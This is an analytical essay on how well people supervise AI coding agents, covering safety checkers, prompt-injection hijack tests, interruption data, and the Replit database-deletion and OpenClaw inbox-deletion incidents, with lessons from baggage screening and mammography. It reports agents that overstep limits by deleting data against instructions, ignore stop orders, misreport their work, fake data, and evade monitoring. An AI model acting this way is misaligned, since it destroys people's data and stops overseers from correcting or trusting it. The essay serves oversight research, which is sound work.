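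A denial rate of 1% does not measure how many dangerous actions Auto-review missed. Dangerous actions were too rare in OpenAI's own traffic to test this, so Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases, and Auto-review caught 90.3% of the overeager actions. Artificial cases may be easier than real ones. Anthropic's checker missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data in March but 17% of the real overeager actions, although these were different kinds of danger.

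OpenAI tested whether Auto-review interferes with legitimate work by measuring how often it accepted requests that users had approved. This method is reasonable if nearly all the requests were harmless, as they probably were. But 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so a user's approval is weak evidence that a particular request was safe.

In an evaluation that Anthropic paid for, Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack each of several agents with instructions hidden in what they read. With Auto-review on, 5.8% of the attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 19% when Codex had full access. Auto-review therefore seems to have stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. No attempt succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. However, fewer than one in a thousand had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models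 with permission checks off, so that result is mostly due to the models rather than auto mode. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but wanted more independent confirmation. He noted that it still missed 11% of the planted commands, and doubted that any version could stop an agent from installing a malicious package that a project's own instructions told it to use. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

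Neither company treats its checker as a guarantee. OpenAI's own testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. Auto-review also never examines what an agent does inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues add that it can't be relied on against a deliberately deceptive model, which can make its request look harmless. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

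That recommendation depends on people reviewing such changes much more carefully than the testers reviewed their prompts. They might, since someone who switches to manual approval for one risky job sees fewer prompts and knows what is at stake. But the experiment did not test anyone in that position, so their detection rate is unknown. If the checker stays on and the supervisor can only add vetoes, an attentive expert can only raise detection. But if the supervisor replaces the checker, as in manual mode, detection will fall unless the expert catches at least as many dangerous actions as the checker would.

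## How experienced users supervise coding agents

People who have used Claude Code for hundreds of sessions let it work without permission prompts more often than newcomers do, and they also interrupt it more often. If they have learned to watch for trouble instead of approving every step, a test based on permission prompts would understate how well they supervise. Usage records can show how people's habits change, but the published figures don't count the dangerous actions people caught or missed.

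### From approving to interrupting

In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its agents. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval, which lets the agent act without waiting for permission, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. More experienced people also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn begins with the user's message and ends when Claude stops working.

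Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong, and they may also have better instincts for when to do so.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical. It reports the same figures under a heading that says experienced users "don't intervene much more often", and notes that even they don't interrupt more than 90% of turns. The size of the rise depends on whether one counts by turn or by session. If turns were independent, the chance of at least one interruption in a four-turn session would go from about 19% to 31%, which is a noticeable change. A low rate also doesn't prove that users are inattentive, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and many turns presumably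 contain nothing to stop.

Anthropic's explanation implies that people interrupt more when approval is automatic. The post doesn't give separate interruption rates for the two modes, but we can calculate them if we assume that the move from 20% to 40% automatic approval caused the entire rise in interruptions, from 5% to 9% of turns, and that new and experienced users behave alike in the same mode. People would then have to interrupt 1% of turns under manual approval and 21% under automatic approval (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5, and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 21 = 9). That gap is hard to believe, so something else probably changed as well.

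Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. It also notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may have approved actions by hand only because they hadn't changed the setting.

The users with 750 sessions were also unusually active. The analysis covered users who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published it had averaged about five a day. They may have been bolder from the start, and more cautious users may have given up or used the agent less. Anthropic would have to follow the same users over time to find out whether experience changes how people supervise.

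Other records don't clearly show that experienced people interrupt more. In *SWE-chat*, a public collection of almost 18,000 sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. The rate was similar whether the agent wrote some of the code or nearly all of it. These users are early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, so one might expect a rate closer to 9%. However, the two sources may count interruptions differently.

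At Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Employees presumably also gained experience over those months. How often they step in may therefore depend at least as much on how well the agent works as on how well people supervise it.

### Why people interrupt

A supervisor may interrupt an agent to stop a dangerous action, to correct it, because they changed their mind or because of a false alarm. Anthropic had Claude group 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted Claude because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%).

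None of these categories is specifically about preventing harm. They leave out about a third of interruptions, and a "correction" could be an urgent warning that the agent is about to change the wrong database. Some interruptions probably stopped dangerous actions, but most must have had other causes unless dangerous actions are very common. If one action in a thousand is dangerous and a turn contains ten actions, about 1% of turns contain a dangerous action, so even a supervisor who caught every one would interrupt only about 1% of turns for that reason. The interruption rate could therefore rise from 5% to 9% without any improvement in detecting dangerous actions.

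In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 34% of developers said they intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command, and 35% because it was about to modify files it should not touch. More said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Respondents could give several reasons, so these percentages are shares of developers, not of interruptions.

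In the same survey, people who granted agents more autonomy were more likely to approve actions without close review when the agent asked for permission, and no more likely to use other safeguards. This gives some reason to doubt that they make up for the added autonomy in other ways. Wu and colleagues suggest that people who watch the agent may pay less attention to its permission prompts, but they leave this hypothesis for others to test.

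Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined developers' objections in 20,574 sessions, including some from *SWE-chat*. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or complained about an agent. In about 90% of these, the developer had to do extra work or lost trust in the agent, but there was no irreversible damage. Some of the others were serious, such as unauthorised changes to cloud infrastructure that put user data at risk.

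The study deliberately includes only problems that a developer noticed and mentioned, so it can't show what share of problems developers catch. If an agent deleted something and nobody objected, the deletion would not be among the 16,118 episodes. In 23% of the episodes, the agent had misreported the state of its own work, for example by claiming success too early, which is a problem for people who monitor an agent by reading its progress reports.

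Supervisors also cannot watch everything their agents do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Someone who divides their attention evenly between six running agents leaves each one unwatched about five sixths of the time. Employees have built tools in response that help them see what the agents are doing, so a supervisor's success may increasingly depend on what those tools show.

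### Expertise in the task

Session counts measure experience with the tool, which may not bring expertise. *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 52 developers in which AI assistance lowered comprehension scores, except when people used it to get explanations. Someone who has delegated work in hundreds of sessions may therefore have learned less about the code than one would expect from the session count.

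Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looks at expertise more directly, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript and rated the user's apparent expertise on five levels, from novice to expert. The ratings were based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and which of the two more often corrected the other.

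The rating applies only to the task at hand. A senior engineer asking their first question about Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which accounting rules a Python script must enforce and notice when it mishandles an unusual case.

The model also classified sessions by whether users achieved what they set out to do. Anthropic called a success "verified" if the transcript also contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes that matched the work or the user's explicit confirmation. It called a session troubled if there was clear evidence that something went wrong, such as an error, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. An abandoned session was a troubled one that failed without Claude writing any code.

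| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success, troubled sessions | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success, troubled sessions | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned, troubled sessions | 19% | 5–7% (everyone except novices) |

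Anthropic obtained these figures by comparing sessions with the same kind of work, subject, estimated value and month, and by separating software professionals from other users. Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels, with little further improvement up to expert. Similarly, among programmers, near-beginners differ more clearly from experienced people than working professionals do from each other.

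The results for troubled sessions are harder to interpret because experts get into trouble less often. When they do, the problem is usually bigger, and the estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubles from the lowest level of expertise to the highest. Harder problems should make experts look worse at recovering. But novices who get stuck on routine problems may be unusually confused, which would make novices look worse. Adjusting for the estimated value of the work only partly corrects for these effects, so the difference between 4% and 15% could overstate or understate the effect of expertise.

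Occupation mattered much less than rated expertise. People in software-related jobs reached verified success in 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for people in other jobs. In sessions that produced code, the ten largest occupational groups were all within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better. Managers may be good at delegating, or they may just be more likely to tell Claude that the work is done, which counts as evidence of success. Similarly, in Chromium OS code review, a reviewer's familiarity with a file mattered more than a large number of past reviews.

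### A rating that can depend on the result

The expertise rating and the judgment of success come from the same transcript. A user who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert, because the rating depends partly on what the user asks Claude to verify. The test results also provide the hard evidence needed for a verified success. If two users end up with equally good code but only one asked for tests, only that user is likely to receive both the higher rating and the verified success.

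Knowing how a session ended could also influence the model's rating of the user's expertise. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 sessions succeed and that expertise makes no difference, but the model is less likely to rate a user a novice if the session succeeded. It gives that rating in 50 of the 250 successful sessions and 285 of the other 750. Novices then appear to succeed in 50 of 335 sessions (15%), and everyone else in 200 of 665 (30%). The biased ratings alone would reproduce Anthropic's main result.

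In this example, the model labels people novices nearly twice as often when the session doesn't succeed. A bias that strong seems unlikely, so expertise probably helps, but a weaker bias could still exaggerate how much. Anthropic found that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, but a second model given the same ending may make the same mistake. It would be more convincing to rate people from their earlier sessions, or from their first message alone, and then see how the session turned out.

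### Steering an agent and catching a dangerous action

Even if expertise causes all of the improvement, the improvement is in steering, which means getting the agent to do what the user wants and recovering when it fails. The definition of success doesn't require the supervisor to catch dangerous actions, so a session could count as a verified success even if the agent had deleted someone else's files, provided the tests passed and the user was satisfied. Skill at recovering from failures also doesn't help when a dangerous action causes no visible error.

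People also seem to concentrate on planning rather than execution. In Anthropic's sessions, they made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Many dangerous actions are execution decisions, such as the command an agent chose when asked to clean up old branches. Even the 70% may overstate people's independence, since the professional analysts in Anthropic's randomised trial usually followed the agent's preference.

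The accountant in Anthropic's example might steer an agent well without understanding what a shell command deletes. Knowledge of accounting could still help them recognise an unauthorised action. They may know that nobody should alter last year's ledgers, while a programmer who understands the command may see only an ordinary database change. Expertise in the task could therefore help supervisors catch some dangerous actions but not others, and an overall success rate can't show this difference.

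Good steering may also prevent dangerous actions before anyone has to catch them. Tang and colleagues found that agents had misread the developer's intent in 27% of the episodes, and they attributed 44% of those misreadings to vague or incomplete instructions. An expert who says exactly which branches to delete leaves less room for that mistake. But even precise instructions may not be followed, since in 38% of the episodes the agent violated an explicit instruction from the developer.

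Experts may also have more to watch. A typical message from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to about twelve actions and 3,200 words. If the same were true of Anthropic's new and experienced users, the new users' interruption rate of 5% of turns would be one interruption per 100 actions, and the experienced users' rate of 9% would be one per 133. Experienced users would then interrupt more turns but step in less often per action. This calculation is only an illustration, because one analysis grouped people by number of sessions and the other by apparent expertise.

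### Matching interruptions to dangerous actions

Anthropic's interruption rates are compatible with very different levels of skill. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 turns contain a dangerous action.

| | New users | Experienced users who detect more | Experienced users who only interrupt more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns interrupted | 500 | 900 | 900 |
| Dangerous actions stopped | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
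| Interruptions for other reasons | 480 | 840 | 880 |

The two groups of experienced users have the same interruption rate of 9%, but one stops three times as many dangerous actions. To tell them apart, researchers would have to match interruptions to dangerous actions identified by independent graders, then compare users by expertise. The graders should not know whether the user interrupted, because that could influence their judgment. The researchers would also have to check that each interruption came in time, and count interruptions of harmless actions separately, as corrections, changes of mind or false alarms.

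The comparison would also need a separate measure of expertise. Anthropic's rating depends partly on whether the user corrects Claude, so people who interrupt to make corrections may be rated more expert for that reason alone. A short test of the relevant knowledge would avoid this. The comparison should also account for whether approval was manual or automatic, and how many actions each person had to supervise.

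The public transcripts in *SWE-chat* could be a starting point for studying whether expertise helps supervisors catch dangerous actions. They contain about 2 million agent actions, and Anthropic has already used its own classifiers to label some of the sessions by user expertise. The research organisation Transluce has searched the transcripts for misbehaviour and reported severe evasion of monitoring in 1.9% of sessions. Grading the danger of each action would be difficult, though. Tang and colleagues had two people grade the severity of damage in 100 episodes. The two graders agreed on 71% of them, and the model that graded the full set matched their final answers on only 64%.

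Whether *SWE-chat* is large enough depends on how often agents take dangerous actions. A study would need roughly 120 dangerous actions in each group of users to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 15% from one of 30%. The lower figure is close to the 13.6% found in Anthropic's permission-prompt test. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, *SWE-chat* would contain about 2,000 dangerous actions. At one in 100,000, it would contain about 20, and few of those might come from novices, since the users are early adopters. The transcripts also can't show whether a person was looking at the screen. A seeded test during a running session could record that, and researchers would not have to wait for an agent to do something dangerous.

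## Two incidents with an agent that deleted data

Transcripts seldom show what a supervisor was doing while an agent caused harm, but in two well-known incidents the supervisors publicly described what they were doing. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a business founder and investor, returned to a project and found that a coding agent had emptied its live database. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, watched an agent delete her email and couldn't stop it from her phone. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, so Yue knew more than most people about how these systems go wrong.

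Two cases can't show how often novices or experts stop an agent. An expert who stops one in time has little to post about, whereas Yue's post received nearly 10 million views (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*), probably in part because of her job. But the accounts are detailed enough to show at which step each supervisor failed.

### Lemkin's database

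Replit's service builds and publishes software from plain-language descriptions, a practice called "vibe coding". Lemkin used it to build an app for SaaStr, his community for people who run software businesses. Fortune (2025) calls him a software engineer, but TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* calls him an investor, and SaaStr, in its own account, questions whether vibe coding is ready for commercial use without a developer.

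About a week into the project, Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports. He kept using it, but declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. On 18 July, he came back to find the database empty. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent as first saying that something had cleared the data since his last login. After Lemkin pressed it, the agent wrote that it had run a database command without permission because it "panicked" when it saw no data.

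That explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. If the database already looked empty before the command ran, the agent may have misread it, or something else may have erased the data earlier. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although the project was nine days old. The contact records could have been older. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the usual figures for the loss, 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, also appeared in the agent's confession. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database.

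The agent could reach the live data because the app used a single database for both testing and real use. SaaStr admits that the team had not considered this possibility. The freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent, and nothing in Replit's software enforced it. SaaStr says that Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capital letters. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) quotes him on those warnings just after describing a set of fictional records, so some of the warnings may have been about fake data rather than the freeze. Two days after the deletion, Lemkin tried another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds.

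The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, and he believed it. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that reversed database changes. Lemkin tried it anyway, and on 19 July he reported that it had worked.

Masad promised automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollbacks, a mode for planning without changing anything, and agent access to Replit's documentation. Replit took a while to separate the databases for all users. According to its current documentation, some copied apps on its older system shared a database with the original until the company shut those databases down in June 2026.

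### Yue's inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and can direct by text message. Yue ran it on a Mac mini. For weeks, she had let it sort a "toy" inbox of unimportant mail. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to."

Yue attributes what followed to the size of the real inbox, which triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the space fills up, the software replaces older text with a summary. The summary apparently left out the restriction but kept the task. The agent later told her that it remembered the instruction and had violated it, but she had just reminded it by asking, so the reply is weak evidence of what it retained at the time. Her weeks of testing could not have revealed this problem if the toy inbox never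 filled the available space.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes the screenshots. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. One of its commands included the note "Nuclear option" and a plan to trash all mail older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down its processes.

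People soon exaggerated the damage. Ahmed quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling an industry conference that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". Landymore, in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, quotes the agent's own report that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Archived mail still exists, and email services usually keep trashed mail for a few weeks, so Yue could probably have recovered most of it. Landymore does not report whether she did.

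Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters told Yue the single word "stop" would have halted the agent. The release notes for a later version, 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026), support the commenters. They describe an expanded list of stop phrases, so some must have existed already. The additions include "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", two of the messages Yue had sent, although the notes don't mention her. Her other message, "Stop don't do anything", is not listed and might still fail, because the whole message has to match a listed phrase.

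Strict matching keeps the agent running when a user writes "stop archiving the newsletters", which is probably meant to correct the agent, not shut it down. But a frightened supervisor shouldn't have to guess which words will work. A stop button would avoid the problem if it ended both the agent's processes and any commands the agent had already started. One command in Yue's screenshots was a loop meant to continue until all the old mail was gone.

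### Recognising danger without being able to stop it

Lemkin failed at the first step, seeing the action, because he wasn't there when it happened. Once he saw the empty database, he knew that something had gone badly wrong and that he hadn't authorised it. A senior engineer who was away couldn't have stopped the command either.

Yue saw the deletion while it was happening, understood it and knew that she had forbidden it, but she failed to stop it. Her case suggests that a supervisor can recognise danger at once and still lack the means to intervene. It is weak evidence that experts recognise danger faster than non-experts, because the agent had labelled its command in plain English with a plan to trash everything, and anyone who cared about the inbox would have objected.

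OpenClaw apparently had a working stop command, so a lack of means doesn't fully explain her failure to stop the agent. Someone who knew the command might have used it at 6:01. Expertise in alignment research doesn't include knowing a particular agent's stop phrases, and a less eminent person who had spent an hour with OpenClaw's manual might have saved more of the mail.

Technical knowledge might have helped Lemkin. Before starting the agent, an experienced engineer would probably have asked whether the test and live databases were separate, since professional teams routinely keep them apart. After the deletion, an engineer would also have been more likely to look for a backup than to accept the agent's claim that none existed. But expertise doesn't guarantee a careful setup. Yue called her error a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the agent had worked well on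 the toy inbox.

Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known how often AI systems give false answers, "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged the agent when it said the data was gone. By his account, that knowledge would have sped up the recovery without preventing the deletion.

### How fast a supervisor would have to react

If an agent deletes items at a steady rate, the loss is roughly

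items lost = deletion rate × (time to notice + time to understand + time to stop)

Expertise mostly shortens the time a supervisor needs to understand what is happening. Suppose that after Yue first asked what was going on, she took one minute to be sure something was wrong and three more to halt the agent, including the run to the computer. Understanding instantly would have prevented a quarter of the deletions in those four minutes, while an agent that obeyed her first order to stop would have made three quarters fewer.

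Many agents work much faster than hers did. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a case in which Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second. A supervisor who took ten seconds to notice, understand and stop the deletions would have lost about 4,700 files.

Some deletions happen in a single step, so a supervisor can't interrupt them partway. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, lifeof_jer reports a 2026 case in which an agent erased a company's live database and its attached backups in nine seconds, with one request to a cloud provider. A supervisor's only chance to stop it would have been to refuse the request at a permission prompt.

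Yue's instruction to wait for approval was in a message that her agent could lose during compaction. OpenClaw's release notes also refer to a setting that requires approval for commands outside a permitted list. Compaction does not remove this setting, because it is part of the software. The supervisor still relies on the approval prompt to show what a command would do, and the same release fixed a flaw that could hide this behind misleading text.

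### Containment that would have worked for any supervisor

Some safeguards would have protected the data even if nobody had been watching.

| Safeguard | Lemkin's database | Yue's inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live data | Would have prevented the loss | No help once she connected the real inbox |
| Permissions that exclude deletion | Would have prevented the loss | Would have prevented the loss |
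| An effective stop control | No help, because he was away | Would have reduced the loss |
| Backups or recoverable trash | Made the loss temporary | Probably made the loss reversible |

Of these safeguards, only withholding permission to delete would have prevented both losses, and it would have caused little inconvenience. Yue wanted suggestions, and the agent only had to read her mail to make them. She could have given it access without permission to move or delete anything, and then deleted the suggested messages herself. Lemkin's agent needed to change a database while building the app, but it could have worked on a test copy.

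Replit now enforces this separation. According to its documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. However, when the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit applies the agent's structural changes from the test database to the live one. Replit warns about changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy and waits for approval. But if, for example, the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm that it is a rename, Replit drops the data in that column. A founder without an engineering background could easily misunderstand the request for confirmation, so technical expertise may still matter here.

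The planning mode is a weaker safeguard. It keeps the agent from changing the project while the user discusses ideas with it, but SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze. Lemkin wanted the agent to keep working while leaving certain things alone, which requires limits on what it can change.

Backups would have kept the data loss in Lemkin's case from becoming a disaster, but only because the agent had not destroyed them. In the nine-second case, the company kept its database and backups where a single request could erase both. Keeping a copy under a separate account, with credentials the agent could not reach, would have avoided that risk.

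Backups may also restore only part of the lost data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes an agent that destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one. The developer could recover only part of the data from backups. If a company backs up once a day and a deletion is equally likely at any hour, it will lose 12 hours of changes on average and nearly 24 at worst. That may be tolerable for a list of business contacts but probably isn't for a shop taking orders all day, so the shop has more reason to deny the agent write access.

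## Airport screeners and radiologists tested with known cases

Lemkin and Yue learned how well they could stop an agent only after theirs had started deleting things. Airport screeners, who inspect X-ray images of luggage, also look for rare and serious dangers, as do the radiologists and other specialists who read mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. But many of them have to take regular tests with known answers, even though they are already qualified.

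### Artificial threats in real luggage

Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The software alters between 1% and 4% of bag images. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and immediately learns whether the software added it. If it did, the screener inspects the image again with the artificial item removed. If it didn't, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. The screener's score is their detection rate, the percentage of artificial items they caught.

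Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that under European Union rules, screeners at many airports must retrain if they fall below a minimum score. They can't return to screening until they pass a test on interpreting X-ray images. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) write in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that screeners in the United States must also retrain if their monthly score falls below a set standard. They cite research in which detection improved at airports that had adopted the system, compared with airports that had not.

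Computer-based training has also greatly improved screeners' test results for guns, knives, bombs and other items, but its benefits have limits. Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* describes a laboratory experiment in which 16 young adults became more efficient at spotting knives, but the improvement did not carry over to knives of a different size. When researchers compared 134 novices with 134 screeners, practice brought only moderate gains in dealing with awkward angles, overlapping objects and cluttered bags. People differed substantially in this ability, and the differences seemed to last through years on the job. Airports therefore have good reason to test applicants as well as train staff.

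### How much a score reveals

Buser and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many a screener must see before the score means much. This depends on the test's reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them instead of luck. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

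kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

Scores based on about 100 artificial threats had a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a rough comparison of groups. By the formula, reliability would be about 0.82 with 200 threats and about 0.90 with 400, but only 0.19 with 10. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score affects anyone's job. Screeners saw an average of 345 artificial threats every six months, so most could reach that level at first.

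Over the four years, the scores rose and became less informative, because there was less room for screeners to differ. In the first six months, a screener had to see 159 artificial threats for the score to reach a reliability of 0.8. In the last six months the number was 324, and 82% of screeners had not seen that many. The screeners may have become better at their job or started to recognise the images. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, but each library showed only about 250 objects, from four angles. At the average rate, a screener would see each object about five times in four years, or somewhat less often because the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. Supervisors who are tested with the same few planted commands would start to recognise them much sooner.

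Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on artificial threats with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the real items. Those who scored one standard deviation above average on artificial threats had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item, which would raise a 79% detection rate to about 85%. The scores therefore help distinguish better screeners from worse ones. But screeners found a larger share of the artificial threats than of the real ones, so a screener who scores 90% will probably miss more than one real threat in ten.

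A detection rate from covert tests means little unless we know how hard the tests were, because the result depends on how well the testers hide things. At this airport, the odds of finding an item in the hardest tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners elsewhere.

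Artificial threats can be easy to spot because they look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 altered images, and estimated that 34% of such images contained a visible error or an implausible scene. For example, a weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays, but only 8% of images of bags. Screeners who learn to look for these errors could raise their scores without getting better at finding weapons.

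The more serious weakness is that the scores don't count false alarms. The system Buser and colleagues studied recorded only the total number of ordinary bags that screeners rejected. Many of those bags broke a rule, such as the limit on liquids, so rejecting them was correct. A screener who was suspicious of everything could therefore have scored very well. Some systems can insert complete images of harmless bags, which makes it possible to measure false alarms. A seeded test for agent supervisors would similarly need to include harmless actions that look alarming.

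A screener who suspects a bag and learns that the software has not altered its image may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues give this risk as one reason to keep doing covert tests.

### Why people miss rare targets

Airports insert artificial threats partly because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues reported an experiment in which people without special training searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They could look at each image for as long as they liked, so lack of time does not explain the misses.

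Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports similar effects in newly trained airport screeners and in specialists who examine cervical cancer tests. Experienced radiologists also seem to be affected. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, studied 14 radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work, under invented names. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the hospital's screening mammograms showed cancer.

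The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases, half of which had cancer, in a single session and missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in ordinary work, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain those misses. The session also differed from ordinary work in that the radiologists knew they were in a study and no patient depended on them, but one would expect that to make them less careful.

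They also raised fewer false alarms when cancer was rare, flagging 20% of the healthy cases compared with 27% in the session, although this difference could be due to chance. Becoming less suspicious is partly reasonable, because an ambiguous item is more likely to be harmless when dangerous ones are rare. According to signal detection theory, an inspector should flag an item if the evidence is more likely to come from a dangerous item than from a harmless one by a factor of at least

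[(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate] × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If half of the items are dangerous and both errors are equally bad, this threshold is 1. If only one item in a thousand is dangerous, the threshold rises to 999. But if a miss is also 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 again. Losing a company's database could easily be a thousand times as bad as a needless interruption, so supervisors of agents shouldn't necessarily relax just because nearly every request is harmless. People seem to relax anyway. The testers in Anthropic's coding study had approved a long series of harmless requests before the planted command appeared, which may be one reason so many approved it.

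People who often find common items can still miss rare ones. Medical Xpress (2013) describes an analysis of more than 20 million bag searches in a smartphone game about airport screening. Half of the bags contained something to find. Players found items that appeared in more than 1% of bags 92% of the time, but found the 30 rarest items only 27% of the time. A supervisor who regularly rejects an AI agent's clumsy edits may likewise overlook a rare command that sends private keys to a stranger.

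Most attempts to remove the effect have failed. Making people wait before they answered did not work, and neither did showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Wolfe found that a short period of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that this also increased false alarms.

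Becker and colleagues instead scattered extra test items through the task, much as airports do. In one experiment, students searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. One target appeared in 80% of the test items, and detection of that target on the ordinary items rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The other target appeared in the remaining 20%, and its detection rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. In another experiment, one target never appeared in the test items, and people got no better at finding it. If the same is true of agents' actions, planting only deletions as tests will make supervisors better at noticing deletions but not leaks. Practice may carry over better than it did for the students, though, because commands have more in common with one another than a T has with an O.

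Adding test cases may also be no better than having a second person check each image. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over this kind of double screening.

### Test sets for mammogram readers

Measuring a mammogram reader's detection rate from ordinary work can take several years, because cancers are rare and programmes have to wait to learn which ones the reader missed. *Look how far we have come* estimates that there are about 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women screened in high-income countries, and fewer elsewhere.

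In the United Kingdom, all breast screening readers, however senior, must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that gives them sets of 60 cases twice a year. A typical set contains challenging cancers as well as normal and benign cases (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*). The readers include radiologists, other doctors who specialise in breast disease, and radiographers, who are not doctors but have advanced training in reading mammograms. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, an AI system read ten of the same sets so that researchers could compare it with human readers.

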